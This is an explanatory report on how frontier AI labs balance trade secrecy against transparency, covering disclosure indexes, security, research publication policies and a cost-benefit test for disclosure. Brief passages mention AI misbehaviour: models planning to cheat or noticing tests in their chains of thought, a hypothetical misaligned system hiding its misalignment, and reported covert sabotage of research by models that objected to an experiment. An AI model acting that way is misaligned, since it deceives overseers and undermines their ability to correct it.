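# Algorithmic secrecy and transparency at frontier AI labs

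## What labs keep secret and what outsiders ask to know

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies sell or give away access to their models, publish some of their research and keep the rest secret. Governments, customers and outside researchers often want to know more, because they have to judge whether a model is safe and cannot do so from the finished product alone. Transparency here means giving outsiders information they can use to judge a lab's models and conduct.

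### Four kinds of withheld information

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying the lab and without the filters the lab places around its own service. Rival companies, foreign governments and criminal groups would all gain from a copy. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay calling for much tighter security, argues that a model is just a large file on a server, and that an adversary who steals it has matched decades of other people's work. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, by an advocate of full openness who develops fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI, still accepts as a basic reality that OpenAI and Anthropic will not post their frontier weights online.

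An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that improves a model or makes it cheaper to train, such as an architecture (the layout of the model's computations), a training recipe or a technique for preparing data. It is most useful to someone who already has chips, engineers and money, so a competing lab or a state-backed programme would probably benefit more than a criminal gang. Still, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that leaked methods could in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities.

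Training data is the text, code and images from which a model learns, together with the record of where the lab got them and how it filtered them. Competitors could use this information to choose data for their own models, and copyright holders could use it as evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) cites copyright lawsuits as one reason labs stay silent; Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Researchers could use the data to check whether test questions were in the training set, which would make a high test score less meaningful. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which records what Anthropic discloses about its Claude 4 models, shows that the company declined to disclose its largest public datasets, its licensed sources, the total size of the data and its processing techniques. Anthropic did not distinguish between the total size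 and techniques that a rival could copy, and said in every case that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property.

Labs also know what a model can do, which tests they ran and how those turned out, and what went wrong in training or in use. Many of these facts are safety-relevant, meaning that they would change an informed outsider's estimate of the model's risk. Regulators, customers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would benefit from knowing them. Competitors would usually gain little, because they cannot learn how to build the model from a test result, although an attacker might learn which safeguard is weak. Labs also have a legal reason for caution, as Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people those risks later harm.

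An algorithmic secret can also be a safety-relevant fact. For example, a secret training method may make a model harder to oversee.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a model

The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, so that an attempt to copy the weights shows up as unusual traffic. As an illustration, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which a thief would need about 23 days to copy out at one megabyte per second. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise certain actions and controls which software runs on staff computers.

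None of this does much to protect a method, which may fit in a short message or in a researcher's memory. RAND found that algorithmic insights sit in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. It lists 44 ways of attack in nine categories. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed design details of its AI systems.

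Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known description of the problem in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Speaking of Chinese industrial espionage, he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that people trying to steal them "may be succeeding". He was asking the US government for help at the time, and he neither named such a secret nor explained the figure. But the order of magnitude is plausible. Amodei put the cost of the largest training runs in the billions of dollars, and a trick that cuts the cost of a billion-dollar run by a tenth saves $100 million the first time a lab uses it.

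The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that tighter control may also slow a lab's own progress, because if each researcher sees only part of what the company knows, fewer people look at any one problem. Researchers also change jobs, and limits on network traffic don't stop them from taking what they know to a new employer. Amodei himself worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

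### Reasons for secrecy, and the trade secret

Labs and their supporters give three reasons for secrecy. First, a company that has spent heavily on finding a method does not want competitors to get it for free. Second, they want to keep the technology from rival states, above all China. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever dominates this technology will dominate militarily and economically. On that view, a leaked method harms the country as well as the firm. Third, they want to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists. Anthropic's network limits are among the measures meant to keep non-state attackers from getting the weights of models that might help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon.

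These reasons justify some kinds of secrecy better than others. Fear of criminals is a strong reason to secure model weights but a weaker reason to hide a training recipe, because using the recipe requires a data centre. The commercial reason applies most widely, since almost any fact about a product may help a competitor a little.

The commercial reason for secrecy closely fits the legal concept of a trade secret, which US federal law defines as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner can sue a person who obtains it by theft, bribery or breach of confidence, and the government can prosecute. In 2024, as The Cipher Brief recounts, a former Google employee faced charges of stealing AI trade secrets. The owner has no trade secret claim against a competitor who works out the same method independently.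 A patent, by contrast, gives the inventor exclusive rights for a fixed term in exchange for publishing the method. A trade secret has no fixed term, but it ends once the information becomes public, so a lab that publishes a method loses this legal protection as well as its lead over competitors. Because the definition depends on value and secrecy, a trade secret can include information that matters for safety.

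### From open publication to closed methods

AI was a research field before it was a business, and researchers make their names by publishing. Google scientists described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the mixture of its training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was the turning point. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or part of one), then tuned with human feedback. It gave no further details about the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications." It said it would share more with some third parties who could advise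 it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

One part of the report is a good example of how a company can publish a result and keep back what produced it. OpenAI wanted to show that it could forecast a large model's performance from small ones. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Here L is the model's prediction error, C is the computation spent on training, and a, b and c are constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy. But OpenAI did not print the constants, and it scaled the graph so that GPT-4's computation equals 1. A reader can see that the forecast worked and cannot tell how big the run was.

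The report also came with a system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It covered risks from disinformation to cybersecurity and described how outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI withheld its methods and reported on safety in the same publication, and both practices have continued since.

In October 2023, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University warned that companies were becoming less transparent, citing OpenAI as his example, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Safety reporting later slipped in places too. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford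 HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

### What outsiders ask for, and what they get

Many outside requests concern tests and risks, and would not require a lab to publish its training recipe. The publication Transformer found that experts repeatedly asked for three things: test results concrete enough for others to check a lab's safety claims, forecasts of coming risks along with the planned countermeasures, and protection for employees who report lawbreaking or extreme danger. A disclosure with too little detail can be useless. One independent analyst praised OpenAI for publishing its biological-risk tests of o1-preview, but could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk.

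Some researchers ask for more, including the data and the untuned base model, so they can study how training shapes behaviour. For material too sensitive to publish, Interconnects recommends structured access, in which the lab screens people and then lets them work with a model in a secure environment.

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) The Index awards one point for each of 100 items. In the edition of December 2025, 34 items concern the making of the model, such as data and computation, 30 concern the model itself and its tests, and 36 concern its use. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, and the average was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM reached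 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The better-known developers of language models scored much lower:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

The fall since 2024 looks larger than it was because Wan and colleagues rewrote the criteria in between and made several stricter. Of the 100 criteria, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, had disclosed the computation and energy behind its model in 2024 but no longer did so. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of those contacted submitted a report, down from 74%.

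OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they make their models, a category that includes algorithmic secrets and training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and none disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Commercial secrecy explains fairly well why companies withhold their methods, but less well why they withhold information about risks.

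IBM's score of 95 shows that a business can disclose nearly everything on the list. It is weaker evidence that frontier labs could do the same, because IBM had a much smaller investment to protect. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. Releasing a model's weights is also not enough to make a company transparent. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their models in the Index, and all three finished in the bottom half.

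### Chain of thought and distillation

Wan and colleagues also scored whether users can see a model's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it replies. Many labs show users only a summary. OpenAI did so with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

The competitive worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the responses. It doesn't need the weights or access to the lab's network. Brundage observes that a lab can hardly defend against this without making its product less useful. The full chain of thought makes copying easier, because the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the chain contains the steps that led to it.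 A summary gives the user a rough idea of how the model reached its answer but leaves out most of those steps.

The summary may leave out other things too. Someone who reads the full text can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat on a task or remarking that it seems to be in a test. The lab's staff can still look for such passages, but an outside researcher who has only the summary has to trust that nothing important was lost.

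Critics argue that the labs' emphasis on secrecy has become an excuse to tell the public less about their models than they safely could. Others reply that a lab can keep its methods secret and still disclose any information that would do more good than harm.

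## Whether secrecy excuses weak transparency

A lab can have real secrets to protect and also use them as a reason to withhold other things. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the large labs do this, because the labs would withhold the evidence too. The dispute has therefore focused on what a lab stands to gain or lose by telling the public something, and whether anyone else can check its reasons.

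### The excuse argument

The critics' argument does not require anyone to lie. It runs as follows:

1. Only the lab knows what it is withholding.
2. The lab gains by withholding embarrassing facts as well as by withholding methods.
3. Outsiders who hear that an item must stay secret cannot tell whether it is a method or an embarrassment.
4. The lab can therefore say "we must protect our methods" in both cases, and nobody outside can show that it has gone too far.

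Anthropic's answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index fit this description, because the company gave the same commercial reason for withholding several quite different facts about its training data. Readers of the answers have no way to tell whether Anthropic had anything embarrassing to hide.

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and has interests of his own, as a car owner relies on a mechanic who says that the brakes need replacing. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) apply the idea to companies and public bodies whose software makes decisions about people, for example by screening job applicants, with the public as the principal. A company that discloses how its system works risks lawsuits, bad publicity, new competitors and a loss of discretion,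 while the benefits, such as fewer errors, go mostly to other people. So the company will tend to disclose too little and to overstate the danger of disclosing more, even if everybody who works there is honest. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that nobody should take such warnings at face value, though they do not want regulators to ignore them either.

Some trade secrecy claims look odd. New York City school officials have cited trade secrecy as one reason for not explaining to parents how the admissions lottery works, although a city school system has no obvious competitor. Cofone and Strandburg also cite earlier legal research that found companies learn to label embarrassing information a trade secret to stall requests for it.

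Cofone and Strandburg argue that society allows trade secrecy so that a company can earn back what it spent on an invention before competitors copy it. They see no such justification for secrecy where the company could earn the money back anyway, by being first to market or through patents and copyright. Markets also don't reward good work if buyers cannot recognise it. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision software to credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them. This clearly applies to the safety of an AI model, because a customer whose chatbot answers well every day learns nothing about how it would respond to a skilled attacker, or how carefully the lab tested for one.

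Frontier labs only partly fit the account. Cofone and Strandburg call private companies agents of the public mainly where the law gives them duties to other people, as anti-discrimination law does for employers, and AI developers' legal duties are newer and narrower. Labs fit more closely in practice, because they decide how much risk other people bear, and those people cannot see how much care the labs took.

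Buyers suspect a used-car seller who shows no inspection report, because a seller with a clean report would show it. An AI lab's silence is weaker evidence of a problem, because a lab with valuable trade secrets and nothing to be ashamed of may say as little as a lab that is hiding a failure. Silence is still evidence of a problem when the withheld fact would reveal no method. For example, a lab that refuses to publish its result on a standard safety test cannot easily justify the refusal by citing trade secrecy.

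The four steps show that a lab should not be the only judge of what it ought to withhold. This doesn't mean secrecy is wrong, because even a biased lab may be right to withhold everything it does. The claim that secrecy itself does harm needs a further argument.

### Secrecy and uncorrected errors

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had chaired the Avco-Everett Research Lab, argued that in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology, secrecy weakens the side that practises it.

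Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which staff can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from cherished errors, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. An outsider can challenge a cherished error in a journal if the science is open, but if the project is secret, the outsider does not know about the error and insiders settle the matter by political strength. At an AI lab, a bug in the data-loading code would be an ordinary error. A flawed safety test might become a cherished error if the chief executive had already relied on it to announce a launch.

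Kantrowitz cited President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information to show how officials misuse secrecy. The order forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz read the list as a summary of how people use secrecy, and thought that enforcement would get harder as the abuses spread. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American system, describes the usual defence, in which an insider claims that anyone who knew what he knows would agree with him. Citizens and most members of Congress then have to accept his decision. The study describes the secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s as unnecessary.

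Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a short time. The scientific organisations the United States created at the start of the Second World War recruited people with the habits of open science, and he believed corruption takes time to spread.

Kantrowitz's essay offers few cases, and some evidence weighs against his argument. The National Security Agency probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies develop most of their products in secret without obvious decay, and AI labs have made very rapid progress since they stopped publishing their methods. But that progress is weak evidence about safety. A lab learns from test scores and lost sales when a method fails to improve a model. A mistaken belief that a model is safe may have no visible consequence for years, and the people who hold it have little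 commercial reason to look for the mistake. Kantrowitz's argument is therefore more plausible for judgements about safety than for training methods.

In the debate on Reagan's missile defence programme, he accepted secrecy for the designs of decoys, the dummies that accompany real warheads to confuse a defence. But he proposed separate, open research on the general problem of telling decoys from warheads, so that the public could judge whether the programme might work.

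### A few insiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applied similar reasoning to future AI in an April 2025 essay for the group, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expects the company that builds one to keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up its own research. He estimated at the time that labs usually announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it, and he thought this gap would grow. The company would fear public alarm, faster competitors and a government order to stop. It would also need fewer human researchers than earlier secret projects, so fewer people might reveal the secret.

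In that situation, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which worries to act on. Few outside experts would be admitted, because each could leak information. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, argued about it, did calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations to settle them. He thinks the most likely outcome is that the system is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, while the insiders believe it is safe. In some cases the system would try to stop people from noticing the misalignment, so a single missed failure could be catastrophic.

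Secrecy might also fail to hide a project from rival governments. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project in the same way, which would leave the American public as the main group that didn't know. One historical case cannot settle how well a lab could guard itself in future. Amodei shares the worry about spies but concludes that the labs need more protection. If that protection worked, Kokotajlo's argument would be much weaker.

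Kokotajlo used to think that openness in AGI development was bad for humanity. He expected it to start a race, and thought whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power would win. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so news of a milestone would not speed them up much. He also thinks he treated openness too simply, as if a lab had to choose between hiding everything and publishing its weights and code. He had also hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

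Kokotajlo recommends a compromise that would let the public know what the newest systems can do and let scientists study them, while keeping the weights from terrorists. Once its models reached a set score, a lab would publish the results of its best internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. It would also maintain a public safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use, which employees could criticise in public without clearance. Kokotajlo guesses that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the lab's reasoning. He is less sure of these measures than of the general argument.

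### The counter-view

Defenders of secrecy can reply that none of those measures requires a lab to publish a training recipe. Outsiders mostly need to know about capabilities, test results and estimates of risk, and a lab would lose little if rivals learned these things. It can therefore keep its methods secret and still tell the public most of what matters for safety. Interconnects finds that, apart from the weights of frontier models, most of the downsides of transparency concern competition between companies. It recommends supporting people who ask for narrow disclosures, because small increases in transparency already do a lot of good.

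In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of scholars for advice on AI policy. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither individual companies nor the industry as a whole had reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which nobody can improve one thing without giving up some of another. They believe labs could disclose more with minimal, if any, harm to security, trade secrets or innovation.

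A lab can publish what its competitors already know with little damage to its competitive position. It can also describe risks in general terms without helping attackers, especially risks that researchers have already demonstrated in other models. If it finds a specific weakness, it should first warn those who can fix it. Much of the information is already in the lab's files, which reduces the work of reporting it. The lab can give sensitive commercial information to a government that stores it securely.

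Bommasani and colleagues strongly believe that developers could disclose more without harming their competitive position, but their figures support only part of this claim. In the 2024 Transparency Index, developers earned on average 47% of the available points on risks, 31% on measures against those risks and 15% on the effects of their models in use. These low scores show that developers could disclose more, but not that doing so would be harmless to them. Differences between companies are better evidence. If four of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index could publish risk tests at release, the other nine would have to explain why doing the same would harm them much more.

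Labs volunteer some alarming facts, which counts against a crude version of the excuse argument. Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have warned that frontier models are "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create biological weapons. But warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it. Reporting a failed safeguard or a skipped test would be a better sign of candour, because it doesn't help sales.

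### Security by obscurity

Computer scientists have had a similar argument for decades. Its roots go back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble, and that only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later told designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Critics use the term "security by obscurity" for the opposite policy of relying on hiding how a system works to protect it.

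Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that obscurity helps a little, because an attacker has to spend time learning how a system works. But they argue that relying on it is dangerous, because hiding a weakness does not remove it and keeps out people who might have reported it. In one of their examples, companies including AOL and Netflix removed names from user records and released them, believing that nobody could trace the records to individuals. Specialists had voiced doubts well before, but companies took the risk seriously only after researchers showed that they could identify people.

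Security researchers usually tell the developer about a weakness and wait for a repair before telling the public. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite, has pointed out that open code is safer only when people study it and its developers fix the faults promptly.

For AI labs, this experience supports openness about safeguards and safety tests, which are meant to withstand attack or error and which outsiders can help improve. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude from computer security that obscurity will not work for AI. The experience is a poorer guide to training methods. A good cipher still works after the enemy has read its design, but a training recipe loses much of its commercial value once every rival has it, however many people have checked it for mistakes.

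Hall and colleagues argue that computing companies have long warned that openness would harm innovation, but that more openness does not seem to have crippled them. However, much of the openness they describe concerned weaknesses and security designs, and the same companies kept other trade secrets. Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that AI differs from older software. If a lab reveals the measure it uses to judge a system, people may start to aim at that measure, which then stops being a good one. It is also less clear whom to warn about a weakness, since the weakness may lie in the training data and affect the people the data describe.

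### The cost-benefit test

The counter-view amounts to a rule for deciding case by case. In notation that is this report's own, a lab should disclose an item if

B > (1 − k) × L

A restaurant can illustrate each term.

- B is the benefit to the people who would use the information. If the menu states which dishes contain peanuts, some customers avoid a trip to hospital.
- k is the chance that rivals already know the item or soon will. If the restaurant next door has hired the old cook, hiding his sauce recipe protects very little.
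- L is the loss if rivals learn the item from the lab. If nobody else can make the sauce and half the customers come for it, printing the recipe on the menu could ruin the restaurant.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from disclosure. With probability k, rivals know the item anyway and disclosure causes no loss. With probability 1 − k, they don't, and disclosure causes a loss of L. The expected loss is therefore k × 0 + (1 − k) × L. Where attackers are the danger, k depends on what they know and L on what they could do.

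L has to include harm to the public as well as to the lab, such as when a criminal uses a description of a safeguard to get around it. It should leave out the lab's embarrassment and the prospect of stricter regulation. Both harm the lab, but they arise because the public has learned something it can use, and counting them would let the lab treat that as an excuse for secrecy.

Rough judgements are enough to sort many items:

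| Item | Benefit (B) | Chance that rivals or attackers know (k) | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test result for a model on sale | High | Fairly high, since others can run similar tests | Low |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | High | Uncertain | Moderate, since rivals learn what is possible |
| Unrepaired weakness in a safeguard | High for those who can fix it | Low | High until the repair |
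| Training recipe | Low for most outsiders | Rises with time | High |

The hard cases are those where B and L are both high, such as a secret recipe that also makes a model harder to oversee.

The value of k can change quickly. About four months after OpenAI introduced o1, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained it. The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing, but a rival who merely suspects that a method works may gain a great deal from confirmation. Informing only a regulator lowers L, but it also lowers B, because fewer people can use the information. For this reason, Cofone and Strandburg argue that the useful question is what to disclose, to whom and when.

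### Less careful rivals

Disclosure could also make AI more dangerous. If the most careful lab is ahead, its lead gives it time to test a model thoroughly and to delay the release if the tests go badly. If disclosure helps a less careful competitor catch up, the leader loses that time, and the competitor may release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, which would leave everyone worse off, including the people who asked for the disclosure.

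Competitors can learn from much less than a full recipe. A LessWrong commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that Kokotajlo's measures would leak "a large number of bits" of useful information. The commenter argued that publishing internal results would point other companies to the right line of research and help them raise money for it, and that wider access to the models would make distillation easier. The commenter also doubted that American companies spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If so, k may be high for the Chinese government but low for an American competitor.

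The political scientist Kristin Lord has made a similar point about states. In a book that Aftergood (2006) summarised in *The Limits of Transparency*, she warns that information about military capabilities may reveal a country's weakness and encourage a stronger one to attack. A report that one lab is far ahead could likewise make its rivals speed up, unless Kokotajlo is right that they are already going as fast as they can.

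One reply in the LessWrong discussion accepted these as good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but argued that a rule for all companies needs a different assessment. That assessment depends on whether American labs spend more on safety when their domestic rivals are further behind. The discussion produced no evidence on this, and a leading lab might just as well spend the extra time building its next model. Another comment was that information should ideally flow from reckless labs to careful ones. A general duty to disclose might do the reverse if the labs that guard their information best also care most about safety. That is possible, but any lab can consider itself the careful one, and outsiders cannot check the claim without some of the information the lab would withhold.

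Concern about rivals is strongest as a reason for secrecy about training methods and early news of a large advance, and weak as a reason to withhold a failed safety test of a model already on sale. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly beneficial and the later strategic effects to be complex.

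### Who should apply the test

The formula adds up gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. In practice the public gets most of the benefit and the lab bears much of the cost, like a factory owner who pays for a filter so that the neighbours can breathe cleaner air. Suppose that only a share s of the benefit comes back to the lab, perhaps as customers' trust, and that disclosure also brings the lab a private cost R in embarrassment, lawsuits or regulation. To keep things simple, suppose too that the lab bears the whole of L. If it considers only its own interest, it will disclose when

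s × B > (1 − k) × L + R

With s below 1 and R above zero, this condition is harder to meet than B > (1 − k) × L. Some items will pass the public's test but fail the lab's, and the excuse argument is about those items.

The two conditions also suggest a way to detect when secrecy is an excuse, without seeing the secret. If rivals already know an item, k equals 1 and the competitive loss drops out of both conditions. The public's condition then favours disclosure if there is any benefit, but the lab will still refuse if R is larger than s × B. A lab that withholds such an item cannot be protecting its lead. Outsiders can sometimes establish what rivals know, for example when another company has published the same method.

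Outsiders may also struggle to estimate L, because the lab usually knows most about its own lead. The essay from AI Futures Project predicts that project leaders and government officials will exaggerate the loss from disclosure. For many items this will not matter, because the benefit is far larger or far smaller than any plausible loss. In close cases the answer depends on who makes the estimate. The test is therefore still a valid standard, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the lab.

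Outsiders have biases too, so letting those who want the information decide whether it is disclosed would still leave the decision to people with a stake in it. A researcher or journalist who calls for disclosure gains from it and usually loses nothing if the lab's competitors profit. Kantrowitz admitted that scientists, himself included, start with a strong bias in favour of openness.

Cofone and Strandburg propose a procedure in which a company first discloses facts that reveal no secrets. For decision software, these are error rates and how errors are distributed across groups. If the figures look bad, the company has to explain them, and regulators presume that it should disclose more until it shows otherwise. Sensitive details can go to an oversight body instead of the public. A similar procedure for AI labs could start with safety test results and require a lab to justify any gaps.

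Someone independent would still have to see a disputed secret to decide whether it deserves protection, as judges do when they read contested documents in private. Anyone who sees the secret could leak it, and Kokotajlo expects governments to admit very few people for that reason.

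## How labs decide which of their own research to publish

Frontier labs employ many AI safety researchers. They develop ways to stop a model from helping criminals or to detect when it cheats, and they find failures in their own company's models. Other labs could use much of this work to make their models safer, so publishing it is often valuable. If commercial secrecy leads labs to withhold more than they need to, the effect should be visible in how much of their safety research they publish.

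### Anthropic's case-by-case rule

Several of Anthropic's leaders have described on podcasts how the company decides what to publish. Daniela Amodei, its president, said that it publishes its safety research. Nick Joseph, a co-founder, said that it gives other labs as much detail as it can and invites them to reproduce the work. Chris Olah, another co-founder, was more guarded, saying that Anthropic considers each release case by case, "weighing expected safety benefit against capabilities/acceleratory risk". He meant the risk that a safety paper also helps somebody build more powerful models sooner.

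A critic on the forum LessWrong asked whether passing this test commits Anthropic to publishing a paper or only permits it to. Suppose Anthropic finds a new way to catch cheating that would help other labs a great deal without speeding anyone up. If the test only permits publication, Anthropic may still keep the method to itself because customers will pay for it, or because nobody has time to write it up. The critic thought Olah had promised only this weaker version, under which outsiders learn very little when a paper doesn't appear.

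The critic had counted only about five Anthropic papers that year and inferred that its large safety team was withholding a lot of research. This is weak evidence, since good research is slow and one paper can contain the work of many people. Another forum member had heard that Anthropic was short of people with enough context and discretion to approve papers that were probably harmless. Such a shortage would cause a backlog even if everyone wanted to publish. The shortage would also be a choice, because a company that cared more about publishing could assign more reviewers.

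Private remarks by Anthropic staff don't settle whether the company withholds research for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, recounts two such remarks. In late 2023 a prominent staff member said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that not everything was published. In 2025 a senior researcher said that staff were largely free to publish, and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The first conversation left the MATS participant with the impression that Anthropic does consider commercial harm, though it leans towards publishing. Olah doesn't mention commercial harm in his description. If the impression is right, Anthropic can withhold a paper for business reasons even when it passes his test.

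Anthropic publishes unwelcome findings about AI. In 2026, it described on its Alignment Science Blog how models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment.

### Google DeepMind's delays

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the summary of the report in *On closed-door AI safety research*, the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish a paper. Former researchers told the newspaper that the lab had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

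A six-month embargo is a sensible way to protect a method. Competitors may well have found the method themselves by the time the embargo ends, so the lab loses less by publishing. But an embargo suits safety techniques poorly, because other companies may meanwhile release several models that the technique would have made safer.

Neither argument applies to a paper that compares Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4. Such a paper need not reveal how Google trained its models, and publishing it would mainly risk the company's reputation. If the former researchers are right, Google DeepMind also used rules meant for protecting strategic work to avoid embarrassment, as critics of secrecy suspect. However, the researchers had left the company, and at least one of them plainly disliked its turn from research towards products.

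Google DeepMind has kept publishing on safety, often at length. In the same spring it released a 145-page safety plan. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for writing the plan down and sharing it, and found it full of detail and answers to objections. In July 2025 several DeepMind researchers co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning as a safety measure, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations.

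Google's reports on individual models have also grown. In April 2025 an expert on AI governance told *Fortune* that the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "meager". The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model released that October, runs to 217 pages and covers misuse, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Google explained that models were advancing quickly and that handling the risks responsibly required more transparency.

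So Google still published some safety work under the stricter rules. But plans and position papers contain little that a competitor could copy, and publishing them usually makes a lab look good. The former researchers were worried about papers that outsiders would never hear of.

### Safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research*, by a MATS researcher, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a lab's decision to hold back important safety research for commercial reasons. The researcher suspects this of executives and of legal, communications and strategy staff, who may have to approve a paper, rather than of the scientists who write it. The researcher reports being confident that labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

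Most of the testimony concerns OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, that most of this work was unpublished, and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had published most of its research on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Both accounts can be true because French-Owen was describing staff who mostly worked on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Gao added that he might be better than most at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, met pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a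 solution.

The MATS researcher proposes several motives, each of which would lead a lab to hold back different work:

| Possible motive | What the lab would hold back |
|---|---|
| Business customers prefer the safest supplier | Techniques that make models more reliable |
| Regulation may become stricter | Techniques that would help competitors comply |
| The public may care more about safety later | Findings that would earn more praise in a few years |
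| A safety technique costs too much to use | The technique, since critics would ask why the lab doesn't use it |
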